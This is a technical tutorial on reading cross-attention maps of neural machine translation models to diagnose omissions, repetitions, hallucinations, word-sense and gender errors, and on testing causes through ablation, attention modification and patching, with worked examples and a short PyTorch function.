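The rows of `norm_map` no longer sum to 1, and rescaling them would be a mistake because a small total shows that the head took little from the source. The shared colour scale should now run from 0 to the largest value in any of the layer's grids. Placing the raw map beside the norm-weighted one also helps. If a dark column under the end token appears only in the raw map, the head was passing on very little through that token.

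## What particular errors look like in attention maps

An error shows up in an attention map if it changes which tokens the model attends to. Omissions, repetitions and complete hallucinations often show up this way. Wrong word senses usually don't, because a model can put most of its attention on the right source word and still choose the wrong translation for it.

A sign in an attention map is more useful if it rarely appears in correct translations and the error rarely occurs without it. Researchers have measured both rates for hallucinations, but the evidence on omissions and repetitions is mainly examples. Most of it also comes from cross-attention combined over all the heads in a layer, so these signs can help confirm what went wrong but don't identify a particular head.

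### Omission

An omitted word tends to leave a nearly empty column. Suppose that a model translates "the old red house" as "la maison rouge" and leaves out "old". The cross-attention of a late layer, averaged over its heads, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token predicted | the | old | red | house | end token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| la | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
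| maison | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| rouge | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| end token | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Column total | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Munz and colleagues translated the German Wikipedia article on machine translation into English, their transformer skipped the word "zweisprachigen" ("bilingual"), which had received very little attention. The English sentence was still fluent, so a reader would have had to compare it with the German to notice the omission. Their recurrent model left the end of another sentence untranslated, and the attention weights for that part were almost zero.

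An empty column is more useful for confirming an omission than for explaining it. Late cross-attention heads mostly point to the source word that the model is about to translate. If the model never translates "old", these heads have no step at which to point to it, so its column stays empty whatever the cause. The row for the step where the translation should have appeared is more informative. In French, "vieille" would come before "maison", so this is the row for "maison", which the model wrote instead. An inspector can compare this row, head by head, with the same step in sentences where the model did translate the adjective.

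Some words have empty columns even in correct translations because they have no counterpart in the target language, like the "do" in "Do you smoke?" when the French is "Fumez-vous ?" The encoder also passes information between source tokens, so a model may get part of a word's meaning from its neighbour's vector. A low column total is therefore weaker evidence of an error for a function word than for a noun or a number.

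Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied German nouns with several meanings and found that many of those with an attention weight below 0.3 remained untranslated. They describe the low weight as the cause, but their data show only a correlation. Their software also overcounted missing nouns. It could not match 501 of the transformer's 6,330 nouns to a known translation, but a manual check showed that 206 of these had been translated correctly, in some cases with a verb.

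In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) tested signs of omission on a much wider range of languages. Professional translators marked omissions in output from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 in 18 translation directions. A detector that looks for unusual attention totals picked up omissions to some extent. A measure based on ALTI, which uses the model's internal calculations to estimate how much each source token contributed to the translation, worked better.

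Even the better measure missed some omissions. In one English-Spanish example, the model dropped a sentence about a tomb, and the score was 0.29, compared with 0.56 for a correct translation of another sentence. But when the model left "in a way" out of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public", the score was 0.61. The annotators counted this as an omission, although the Spanish sentence loses almost no meaning.

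### Repetition

If a model translates a source word twice, the word's column usually has two dark cells and a total near 2. Munz and colleagues found this mistake in both their transformer and their recurrent model, with some very short sentences. In their published example, the translation of the heading "Beispiele" contained "Examples" twice, and the attention display linked the German word to both copies.

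The other translations from the beam search also repeated the word. The correct translation appeared only after Munz and colleagues increased the beam size to four. The fault may therefore lie partly in the search, or in how the model scores very short translations, and inspecting single heads may not explain it.

A source word that needs several target words or pieces, such as "übermorgen", normally has a high column total. This false alarm is easy to rule out by checking whether the linked target words are the same.

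Repetitions can also occur without the sign. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) includes several that its attention-based detector missed. In one, "Design und Formgebung" became "design and design". Both German nouns can mean "design", so each copy may have its own source word, in which case neither column would stand out.

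A text search can find severe repetitions without any attention map. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested a rule that flags a translation if its most frequent four-word phrase occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source, and an automatic quality score places the translation in the worst 1%. In a set of 3,415 translations with human annotations, the rule flagged 32, all of which contained erroneous repetitions, but missed 54 others that also contained them.

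When a translation repeats a word, the cross-attention map can help find where the second copy came from. If most of the weight in the second copy's row is on the source word, the model probably translated that word again. If the weight is on the end token instead, the copy more likely came from the target prefix, and the decoder self-attention maps are worth checking next.

### Hallucination

Researchers most often associate hallucination with a pattern in which nearly every row of the attention map has its weight on the same few source tokens, usually the end token or punctuation. In *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019) noticed this pattern in a French-English transformer for social media comments. The model turned "T'as trouvé un champion on dirait!" ("You got yourself a champion it seems!") into an unrelated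 remark about videos. When it hallucinated, almost all the attention in the last decoder layer, averaged over the heads, went to the end token. Guerreiro and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues (2018) and Raunak and colleagues (2021) also associated this pattern with models that ignore the source.

Bérard and colleagues traced the hallucinations to the training data. Most were variants of a few phrases, all of which came from CommonCrawl, a collection of text from the web. Some of its sentence pairs were misaligned, meaning the two sentences were not translations of each other. When the model processed such a pair by forced decoding, it produced the same kind of attention map as during a hallucination.

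They used this similarity to clean the data. They trained a model on the unfiltered data, ran it on every CommonCrawl pair by forced decoding, and recorded the attention weights. For each pair, they calculated the entropy of the weights and the share of French words whose total attention fell below limits between 0.2 and 0.5. They then chose thresholds by hand to remove as many misaligned pairs as possible while keeping the good ones.

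The sentence-length filter removed most of the hallucinations without using attention weights. After this filter and a similarly simple language filter, 10 hallucinations remained in the test output. The attention filter eliminated them by removing another 0.5% of the training data, but the BLEU score fell from 39.6 to 38.7. Changing an attention head in this system would not have removed the cause of the hallucinations.

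The same pattern is common in correct translations. Guerreiro and colleagues trained a German-English transformer, used it to translate about 1.3 million other sentences, and scored the translations with several detectors. Professional translators then examined a sample of those with the worst scores. One detector measured how much attention went to the source end token, and almost all the translations it flagged were correct. This fits the finding in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* that the end token adds almost nothing to a head's output, however large its attention weight.

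The annotated set contains 2,048 correct translations, 1,073 with ordinary errors and 294 hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 are fully detached from the source, 90 are strongly but not fully detached, and 86 are oscillatory, meaning they repeat words or phrases by mistake. In one fully detached hallucination, the model translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows as "The staff were very friendly and helpful".

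### Comparing attention with that of good translations

Instead of looking for one fixed pattern, the detector in the optimal-transport paper measures how far a translation's attention differs from that of good translations. Guerreiro and colleagues average the cross-attention heads of the last decoder layer and calculate the share of all attention that each source token receives:

$$\pi_j=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i \alpha_{ij}$$

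$\alpha_{ij}$ is the average weight from target token $i$ to source token $j$, and $I$ is the number of target tokens. The shares sum to 1.

The detector calculates up to two scores from these shares. The simpler one is the distance from a uniform distribution, in which each of the $J$ source tokens receives the same share:

$$s_{\mathrm{unif}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left|\pi_j-\frac{1}{J}\right|$$

A high score means a few tokens receive most of the attention. In the "maison rouge" example from the first section, the three source tokens receive shares of about 0.33, 0.38 and 0.28, so the score is 0.05. If every row instead had a weight of 0.90 on the end token and 0.05 on each of the other two, the score would be 0.57.

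The other score compares the shares with those of good translations. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Total movement is the amount of attention moved multiplied by the distance it moves, so moving a share of 0.5 by three positions counts as 1.5.

The good translations come from the 250,000 held-out sentences for which the model's output had the highest COMET scores. For each new translation, the detector selects up to 1,000 good translations within 10% of its length, calculates the distance to each, and averages the four smallest distances. A translation therefore gets a high score only if even its nearest matches are far away.

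The combined detector first computes the uniform score. If this exceeds the 99.9th percentile for the good translations, the detector rescales it and uses it as the final score. Otherwise, it uses the distance to good translations. The calculation needs no training or graphics processor, and it took just over four minutes for all 3,415 translations.

The table compares this detector with others. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so chance is 50%. The false positive rate is the share of non-hallucinated translations that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations. All figures are percentages.

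| Detector | AUROC, all types | False positive rate | AUROC, fully detached | AUROC, strongly detached | AUROC, oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source words with a total below 0.2 | 79.4 | 72.8 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 |
| Distance from uniform attention | 80.4 | 72.2 | 96.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 |
| Distance from good translations | 84.2 | 48.2 | 88.2 | 77.6 | 87.8 |
| Combined attention detector | 87.2 | 47.6 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
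| Average log-probability of the translation | 83.4 | 59.0 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 26.9 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Most of these methods find fully detached hallucinations easily. When set to catch 90% of them, the combined detector wrongly flags only 3.6% of other translations. Using the model's own probabilities is almost as good, at 4.6%, but using only the distance from good translations raises the rate to 36.6%. For strongly detached hallucinations, the combined detector's false positive rate is 64.6%, and many of these translations have attention that looks normal. The best method overall is LaBSE, a separate model that compares the meaning of the two sentences.

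The distance from good translations is particularly effective at detecting oscillatory hallucinations, partly because of sentence length. A translation full of repetitions is too long for its source, so the detector compares it with good translations of much longer sentences. When Guerreiro and colleagues selected the good translations at random instead of by length, the AUROC for all hallucinations fell from 84.2% to 80.7%.

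At a false positive rate of 47.6%, catching 90% of the 294 hallucinations in this set would also mean flagging about 1,480 of the 3,121 other translations, so only about 15% of the flagged translations would be hallucinations. The set consists largely of translations that some method had already found suspicious, so the false positive rate may be lower in ordinary output, but hallucinations are also much rarer there. Guerreiro and colleagues also tried a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary translations. If 0.2% of a system's translations are hallucinations, a rate at the lower end of those in earlier work, at most a fifth of the flagged translations could be hallucinations.

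The detector also missed small detachments, mild repetitions and exact copies of the source. A copy has a clean diagonal map, so Rikters had to add a separate penalty for overlap with the source.

The evidence is mixed on whether these results carry over to other models. Guerreiro and colleagues found similar trends for Romanian-English and Nepali-English, although they derived the hallucination labels for these pairs from general quality ratings. Dale and colleagues tried the detector on NLLB-200. They reproduced the original results on the German-English data, but on their own 18 translation directions the detector was close to chance at finding hallucinations. They suspected that NLLB-200's generally heavy attention to the end token was responsible, but removing that token from the calculation did not help much. The average log-probability was more reliable across languages.

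An inspector should therefore check whether the pattern separates known hallucinations from correct translations in the model at hand before relying on it.

### Wrong word sense

The German noun "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people, and only the other words in the sentence show which is right. Tang and colleagues found that the models they tested did not put more attention on those other words when translating an ambiguous noun, contrary to their hypothesis.

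They trained a recurrent model and a transformer on 5.9 million German-English sentence pairs and had them translate sentences from ContraWSD. For every noun, they recorded the attention weight it received at the step when the model wrote its translation. The transformer had eight decoder layers with eight heads each, and they took the largest weight among the heads in each layer and averaged these weights over the layers.

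| Source words | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous nouns | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| All nouns | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| All words | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Both models gave ambiguous nouns at least as much attention as other nouns. Tang and colleagues conclude that the encoder has already added the necessary context to the noun's vector, so the decoder mainly needs to find the noun. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, 2019) is a follow-up study of the encoder's role.

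Translating a word in the wrong sense typically leaves no visible sign in cross-attention. The invented example in which "Ufer" had a weight of 0.78 on "banks" is realistic in this respect. Accuracy was higher when the ambiguous noun had a higher weight, but part of this difference comes from nouns with low weights that the models didn't translate at all.

Attention to context is not a dependable sign either. In one sentence, the noun "Stelle" could mean a job or a location, and the words "garantiert" ("guarantees") and "Leuten" ("people") pointed to a job. The transformer's last layer put weight on both words when the model wrote "job". The recurrent model put only a little weight on "Leuten" and still translated the noun correctly. Tang and colleagues did not compare attention to context in correct and wrong translations, so it is unknown whether low weights on context words predict an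 error.

The training data are often a better place to look for the cause than the attention maps. About 81% of the transformer's errors involved senses that occurred fewer than 2,000 times in the training data. The models were likely to get rare senses wrong even when they put a lot of attention on the noun. Counting how often the correct sense occurs is quick and worth doing before inspecting any heads.

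If the model gets a common word sense wrong, the best place to look is encoder self-attention, in the row for the ambiguous noun and the columns for the words that settle its meaning. Raganato and colleagues' experiment supports this, because disabling the one learned head in each encoder layer made the model worse at choosing word senses. However, their result does not show which words the head drew on, and Tang and colleagues excluded nouns that the tokenizer splits, which tend to be rare.

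### Wrong gender

Gender errors often involve a cue elsewhere in the sentence. In "The teacher finished her lunch", "her" shows that the German translation should begin with "Die Lehrerin". If the model writes "Der Lehrer", a low attention weight on "her" is the obvious sign to look for.

The row for "Der", the first wrong word, is the one to examine. Once the model has written a masculine article, "Lehrer" is the grammatical continuation, so the next row may show a head working normally on a target prefix that is already wrong. The same applies to later adjectives and pronouns that agree with the noun.

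How the cue reaches the translation depends on the type of model. In an encoder-decoder model, "teacher" can receive information from "her" through encoder self-attention, even though "her" comes later. Cross-attention may then go to "teacher" alone, and a low weight on "her" would be harmless. In a decoder-only model, the mask prevents "teacher" from receiving information from "her", so the row that produces the article must get the cue from "her" itself or from a later token that already encodes it.

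Vig's GPT-2 example of "She" and "nurse" shows what such a link can look like. But it covers only one head and two English texts, so it doesn't show how often the link appears in correct output. Caution is also warranted because Mąka and colleagues found that a high weight need not influence the model's choice.

Translating the sentence twice, changing only "her" to "his", makes the map easier to interpret. If the model writes "Der Lehrer" both times, low weights on the pronoun in both the encoder and the cross-attention maps would suggest that little of the gender cue reached the decoder. High weights would suggest that the cue was available but that something else outweighed it, such as a strong association between "teacher" and the masculine form in the training data. Pairs in which the model does change the gender can serve as controls.

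The two maps may also look identical when the model chooses correctly both times. A head can give "his" and "her" the same weight and still pass on different information, because the two words have different value vectors. If the source contains no cue, as in "The teacher finished lunch", a low weight on other words gives no information about the gender.

### How far to trust each sign

This evidence comes from translation models that date from 2022 or earlier and all have cross-attention. Neither the thresholds nor the coverage scores carry over directly to decoder-only models. In Sarti and colleagues' 2025 test of larger models, including a decoder-only one, average attention entropy was barely better than chance at finding wrong words.

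| Error | Typical sign | Strength of evidence | False alarm to rule out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nearly empty column for the missing word | Moderate: clear examples, and some success in 18 translation directions | A word that needs no counterpart in the target language |
| Repetition | One source word linked to two copies, with a column total near 2 | Weak for the map itself: a few examples | A source word that needs several target words or pieces |
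| Hallucination, fully detached | Most rows concentrated on a few source tokens | Strong for one German-English model, but close to chance for hallucinations in general with NLLB-200 | Heavy attention to the end token in a correct translation |
| Hallucination, partly detached | No reliable sign | Moderate: many cases look normal even to the best attention detector | Any unusual map, since ordinary errors and correct translations also produce them |
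| Wrong word sense | Usually none in cross-attention; possibly a weak link to the context in the encoder | Moderate for the absence of a sign, weak for the encoder link | Low attention to context words, which also occurs in correct translations |
| Wrong gender | Possibly a low weight on the gender cue | Weak: one GPT-2 example and an inference from how the models work | A cue that has already reached the noun through the encoder |

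## Testing whether a head causes an error

A head whose attention differs between errors and controls may not cause the errors. To find out, an inspector has to intervene on the head and see whether the translation changes. Since 2019, researchers have argued about how much an attention map explains without such a test.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed two conditions that attention weights should meet if they explain a model's output. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and moving the weights to other words should change the output. They tested recurrent models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They left out translation, a field in which they had the impression that few people were concerned with interpretability.

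To test the first condition, they compared the attention weights with two other measures: gradients, which show how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each input word, and the change in output when each word is left out in turn. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.44 for negative film reviews and only 0.07 for posts about baseball. In a simpler model whose encoder processed each word separately, the averages rose to 0.67 and 0.79. This matters for attention maps from translation models because a transformer's encoder also mixes information between words.

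Weak agreement with gradients is not conclusive, however, because the other measures are imperfect too. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes explanation methods in general as prone to disagreement. In Jain and Wallace's data, though, the two comparison measures agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention. Serrano and Smith removed words to see how soon a classifier's decision flipped. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they found that attention weights combined with their gradients predicted the important words better than the weights alone.

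To test the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste". They replaced these weights with a set concentrated on "was", and the output was practically the same. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that highlighting the words with the most attention can mislead.

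Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the model would never have produced these alternative weights. It learned its attention together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the attention from those parameters and invented new weights for each text. With only two possible answers and an average of 179 tokens per film review, many different weightings also lead to the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so a second possible explanation does not refute the first.

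When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models with equal attention weights for every word, accuracy barely fell on some datasets. They excluded the two news datasets because attention can't explain much where the model doesn't need it. They then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

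The alternative weights were also less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested them in a simple network that processed each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights (F1, where 1 is perfect). On one of the four datasets, hospital records of anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

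A row of an attention map gives a plausible account of where a head took its information, but other weights might have produced the same word. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that, on some data, attention changed considerably when they retrained the same model from a different random start. A finding about a particular head therefore applies to one saved model and may not hold after retraining.

### Disturbing the attention of translation models

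The overview *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites the argument that attention's value as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The most relevant evidence here is from *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* by Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), who trained a recurrent German-English model with a single set of attention weights. They changed these weights for one output word at a time, leaving the rest of the translation alone. The table shows how often the model still produced the same word.

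| Change to the attention weights | Function words unchanged | Content words unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Random reordering | 33% | 6% |
| Equal weights | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| All weight on the word that had the most | 71% | 83% |

In one sentence, the model translated "verfügbar" as "accessible" with most of its attention on "verfügbar". It still produced "accessible" when "verfügbar" received no attention and "alle" ("everyone") received the most. This happened in only a minority of cases for content words, so the attention map is more reliable for nouns and verbs than for prepositions. It is also less reliable for pronouns, since at least one of the three changes left "it" unchanged in 72% of cases and "they" in 69%.

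The model still produced the end token in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues therefore advise against using attention to investigate translations that stop too early. They cite earlier evidence that some units in recurrent models track length. If a translation lacks its last clause, the cross-attention row for the end token is unlikely to explain why.

In a second study, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar counted the words that changed under all three disturbances. In Czech-English and German-English models, 76% to 78% of content words and about a third of function words changed. They then trained the models further, penalizing them for keeping the original word when attention was disturbed. This raised the shares to 89% for content words and 82% to 86% for function words. Translation quality did not fall,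 so two models of similar quality can differ in how trustworthy their attention maps are.

Neither study tested a transformer. Moradi and colleagues expected larger models to do worse because their decoders are better at predicting the next word. A transformer also has several heads working in parallel, so disturbing one should change fewer words than disturbing all of a recurrent model's attention.

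More recent evidence shows that attention can look the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined what happens when a language model is told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word anyway, its attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These averages cover all heads and layers, so differences in single heads could have cancelled out. Still, if every head in a translation model has similar attention patterns in errors and controls, those patterns are probably not the cause of the errors.

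### Ruling out the other stages

The easiest test is to force the model to output the right word and then let it continue translating. *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) presents a debugging tool that includes this test. It divides translation into five stages, any of which can introduce an error: encoding the source, decoding the target prefix, attending to the source, predicting the next word, and searching for the best complete translation.

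Their main example is the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" ("The longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets"). The model left out "dark" and wrote "when it gets to the streets". Strobelt and colleagues examined each stage in turn:

- **Encoder.** The tool looked up the 20 encoder vectors from the training data that were closest to the vector for "dunkel". Most came from similar uses of the word, so the encoder seemed to have represented it correctly.
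- **Decoder.** The same search for the decoder vectors at "gets" and "streets" found training sentences that continued with "dark", "darker" or "darkness".
- **Attention.** After "gets", the model put a very high weight on "dunkel".
- **Prediction.** The model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark".
- **Search.** "Dark" did not appear anywhere in the beam search tree.

"Seq2Seq-Vis" describes a mistranslation in which forcing the model to write "dark" after "gets" made the rest of the translation correct. The paper concludes that the beam was probably too narrow. Looking for a faulty head would have wasted time, because the attention was already on the right word.

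Comparing the probabilities of the complete translations can separate search errors from model errors. Suppose the model gives "to" a probability of 0.42 and "dark" 0.40. The rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.20 after "to" and 0.35 after "dark", so the complete translations have probabilities of 0.084 and 0.140. The model gives the correct translation, with "dark", the higher probability, so the search missed it. If the faulty translation had the higher probability, a wider beam would not reliably help. The comparison should use the same length correction as the search.

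A user can also run the test without Seq2Seq-Vis by passing the target prefix, ending in the forced word, to `generate` in the Transformers library as `decoder_input_ids`. If the rest of the translation is then correct, the fault lies in that one choice, and its attention row is the one to examine. If the model immediately makes another mistake, it may have processed more of the source incorrectly. As a control, the inspector can force a wrong word into a correct translation. If the model continues fluently after that word too, its fluent continuation after the right word is weak evidence that the fault was in one choice.

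### Correlating the weight with correctness

The next test uses attention weights that the inspector has already saved. For each sentence, it takes the weight that a head gives to the relevant link, such as the one from a pronoun to its noun, and records whether the model chose correctly. Mąka and colleagues measured the relationship with the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for the case where one of the two quantities can only be 0 or 1:

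$$r_{pb}=\frac{M_1-M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

$M_1$ is the mean weight in the correct cases, $M_0$ is the mean weight in the wrong ones, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the weights, and $p$ is the proportion of correct cases. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

For example, a head might give the link weights of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in six correct translations and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in four wrong ones. The means are 0.7 and 0.3, and the standard deviation is about 0.25:

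$$r_{pb}=\frac{0.7-0.3}{0.25}\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4}\approx 0.78$$

Real correlations are much lower. The strongest correlation for any head in Mąka and colleagues' Opus-MT models was only somewhat above 0.3. The coefficient also depends on the proportion of correct translations, because its square-root term is 0.50 when half are correct but 0.22 when 95% are. The same difference in means therefore produces a smaller correlation when the model translates most of the test set correctly.

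Attention weight and correct output may be positively correlated because both depend on something else. For instance, a distant noun might receive less attention and also be harder for the model to use. Calculating the correlation separately for each distance between pronoun and noun would show whether distance explains it.

A head can affect the translation even if its correlation is near zero. If a head gives the link a weight of 0.95 in every sentence, the weight doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything, even if the model depends on that head. Mąka and colleagues also found heads with a low correlation where changing the attention had a large effect.

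Shuffling the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the sentences is a good control for chance. After each of, say, 1,000 shuffles, the program records the highest correlation among all the heads. A correlation found with the original labels deserves further attention if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This comparison accounts for the number of heads searched.

### Disabling the head

Ablation means disabling a head and translating the sentences again. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Mąka and colleagues instead set all the head's scores to zero before the softmax, so that it gave every available token the same weight. They did this only in the rows for the words that depended on context, so the head worked normally everywhere else.

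The choice between these versions can affect the result. In Moradi and colleagues' recurrent model, 53% of function words stayed the same when the attention weights were made equal, but only 9% did when the weights were set to zero. A head with equal weights still passes on an average of the source, whereas a head with no output may put the model in a state it never encountered in training. The result is more convincing if both versions have the same effect on the error.

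The inspector should disable the head in both the errors and the controls:

| Effect on errors | Effect on controls | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Many become correct | Little change | The head pushes the model towards the error |
| Little change | Many become wrong | The head supports the right choice, and may be failing to do so in the errors |
| Little change | Little change | The head is not involved, or other heads can replace it |
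| Many become correct | Many become wrong | The model was undecided, or the change disrupts it in general |

Because the errors can only improve and the controls can only get worse, almost any disturbance will correct a few errors and spoil a few controls. The suspected head's effect therefore needs to be larger than that of other heads in the same layer. Recording the difference in log-probability between the right and the wrong word can also reveal an effect too small to change the model's choice.

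Translating a separate set of ordinary sentences with the head disabled shows whether the effect is limited to the error. If the model also omits words or produces incoherent translations, the head contributes to translation more generally, and the test provides little evidence about the particular error.

Ablation requires more computation than correlation. Testing all 144 heads of Opus-MT English-German on 400 sentences takes 57,600 forced passes, while the correlation needs only 400. Ablation also can't test a head's links separately, because disabling a cross-attention head removes its links to both the source pronoun and the source noun.

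### Setting the attention to a chosen value

Attention modification tests one link at a time. It gives chosen tokens a fixed total share of the head's attention, $C$, and leaves the scores of all other tokens unchanged. Mąka and colleagues' formula gives the new score for each chosen token:

$$\tilde H_{ij}=\log\left(\frac{C}{|\mathcal{X}|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k\notin\mathcal{X}}\exp(H_{ik})\right)$$

$H_{ik}$ is the original pre-softmax score between the token being updated, $i$, and another token, $k$. $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of chosen tokens, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ is their number.

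The formula follows from the softmax. If $h$ is the new score and $E$ is the sum of the exponentials for the other tokens, the chosen tokens together receive

$$C=\frac{|\mathcal{X}|\,e^{h}}{|\mathcal{X}|\,e^{h}+E}$$

Solving for $e^h$ and taking the logarithm gives the new score. $C$ must be below 1 because a share of 1 would require an infinite score.

The "maison rouge" head had scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "maison", "rouge" and the end token. To raise the end token's weight to 0.99, the calculation first adds the exponentials of the other two scores, 7.39 and 2.72, which gives 10.11. Since $0.99/0.01=99$, the new score is

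$$\log(99\times 10.11)\approx 6.91$$

The table also shows the result of lowering the end token's weight to 0.01.

| | maison | rouge | end token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original weight | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Score for C = 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 6.91 |
| Weight for C = 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.990 |
| Score for C = 0.01 | 2 | 1 | −2.28 |
| Weight for C = 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

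"Maison" still has about 2.7 times the weight of "rouge" in every case. If the chosen set contains several tokens, they share $C$ equally. This function applies the formula to one row of scores:

```python
import math, torch

def set_attention(scores, chosen, C):
    others = torch.ones_like(scores, dtype=torch.bool)
    others[chosen] = False
    changed = scores.clone()
    changed[chosen] = (torch.logsumexp(scores[others], dim=0)
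                       + math.log(C / (len(chosen) * (1 - C))))
    return changed

row = torch.tensor([2.0, 1.0, 0.0])
print(torch.softmax(set_attention(row, [2], 0.99), dim=0))  # 0.0073, 0.0027, 0.9900
```

The scores exist only inside the attention module, so the function has to run there, after the module calculates the scores and before it applies the softmax. Mąka and colleagues published code that does this with the Transformers library.

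They set each link to 0.01 and to 0.99 and measured the change in accuracy. Maka and colleagues later distinguished three properties that these tests can separate. A head attends to a link if its average weight on it is high. The link is necessary if accuracy falls when the weight drops to 0.01, and beneficial if accuracy rises when the weight increases to 0.99. Mąka and colleagues interpret the combinations as follows:

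| Attends to the link? | At 0.01 | At 0.99 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Worse | Better | The head helps, and could help more |
| Yes | Worse | No gain | The head already helps as much as it can |
| Yes | No loss | Better | The head attends too weakly in some sentences, while other heads support the correct cases |
| Yes | No loss | No gain | The head probably serves another purpose |
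| No | No loss | Better | The head could help, but the model doesn't use it this way |
| No | No loss | No gain | The head is irrelevant to this choice |

If translations improve when a head's attention is forced to 0.99, this identifies a possible repair but doesn't show that the head caused the errors. A head that didn't attend to the link in any sentence can't explain why only some sentences went wrong, even if forcing its attention corrects the errors.

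More moderate values are better for finding a cause. If a head gives the link a weight of 0.60 in the controls and 0.15 in the errors, the inspector can swap the two values. If the swap removes the errors and produces similar ones in the controls, the difference in attention probably contributes to the mistake. If nothing changes, the low weight was probably a side effect, unless other heads compensated for the swap.

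A loss at 0.99 is hard to interpret because raising one weight lowers the others. In the example, the weight on "maison" falls from 0.67 to 0.007, and the model may have needed it. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregarded losses at 0.99 and gains at 0.01. A gain at 0.99 can also be hard to interpret if the head was previously attending to something harmful. The inspector can check by raising the weight on an unrelated noun at a similar distance. If accuracy improves just as much, the improvement came from taking attention away from the other tokens.

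The number of model passes grows with the number of links. Mąka and colleagues studied one link in the encoder and two each in cross-attention and decoder self-attention. For Opus-MT, this makes 240 pairs of a head and a link, and testing each pair at two values on 400 sentences takes 192,000 passes. Language models have thousands of such pairs, so Mąka and colleagues first use gradients to select the most promising ones.

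### Patching in a correct run

Patching copies part of a run in which the model chose correctly into a run in which it made the error. Attention patching copies a head's attention map, while activation patching copies internal vectors, such as the head's output. According to Maka and colleagues, researchers have widely used activation patching to find the components responsible for a model's behaviour.

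Suppose that a model translates "The teacher finished her lunch" with the masculine "Der Lehrer", but correctly begins "The singer finished her lunch" with "Die Sängerin". The procedure has four steps:

1. Check that both sentences split into the same number of tokens and that "her" is in the same position. Otherwise, the rows and columns won't match.
2. Run the correct sentence up to the point where the model chooses the article, and save each head's attention map and output.
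3. Run the faulty sentence up to the same point, replacing one head's map or output with the saved version.
4. Measure how far the preference between "Die" and "Der" moves towards that of the correct run.

The last step can use the log-probability of "Die" minus that of "Der". If this difference is 2.0 in the correct run, −1.0 in the faulty run and 0.5 after patching, the patch has recovered 1.5 of the 3.0 points lost, or 50%.

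Comparing the two kinds of patch helps locate the problem within the head. If patching the attention map alone restores "Die", the head was attending to the wrong tokens. If only the output patch restores it, the head was probably attending to the right tokens but receiving or passing on different information from them, so its attention map would look normal.

Patching the output can also transfer unwanted information, because "singer" might favour the feminine form in this model for reasons unrelated to "her". As a control, the inspector can patch from "The singer finished his lunch" if the model translates it with "Der Sänger". This patch should not favour "Die". Patching in the opposite direction, from the faulty run to the correct one, shows whether the head's faulty behaviour is enough to produce the error.

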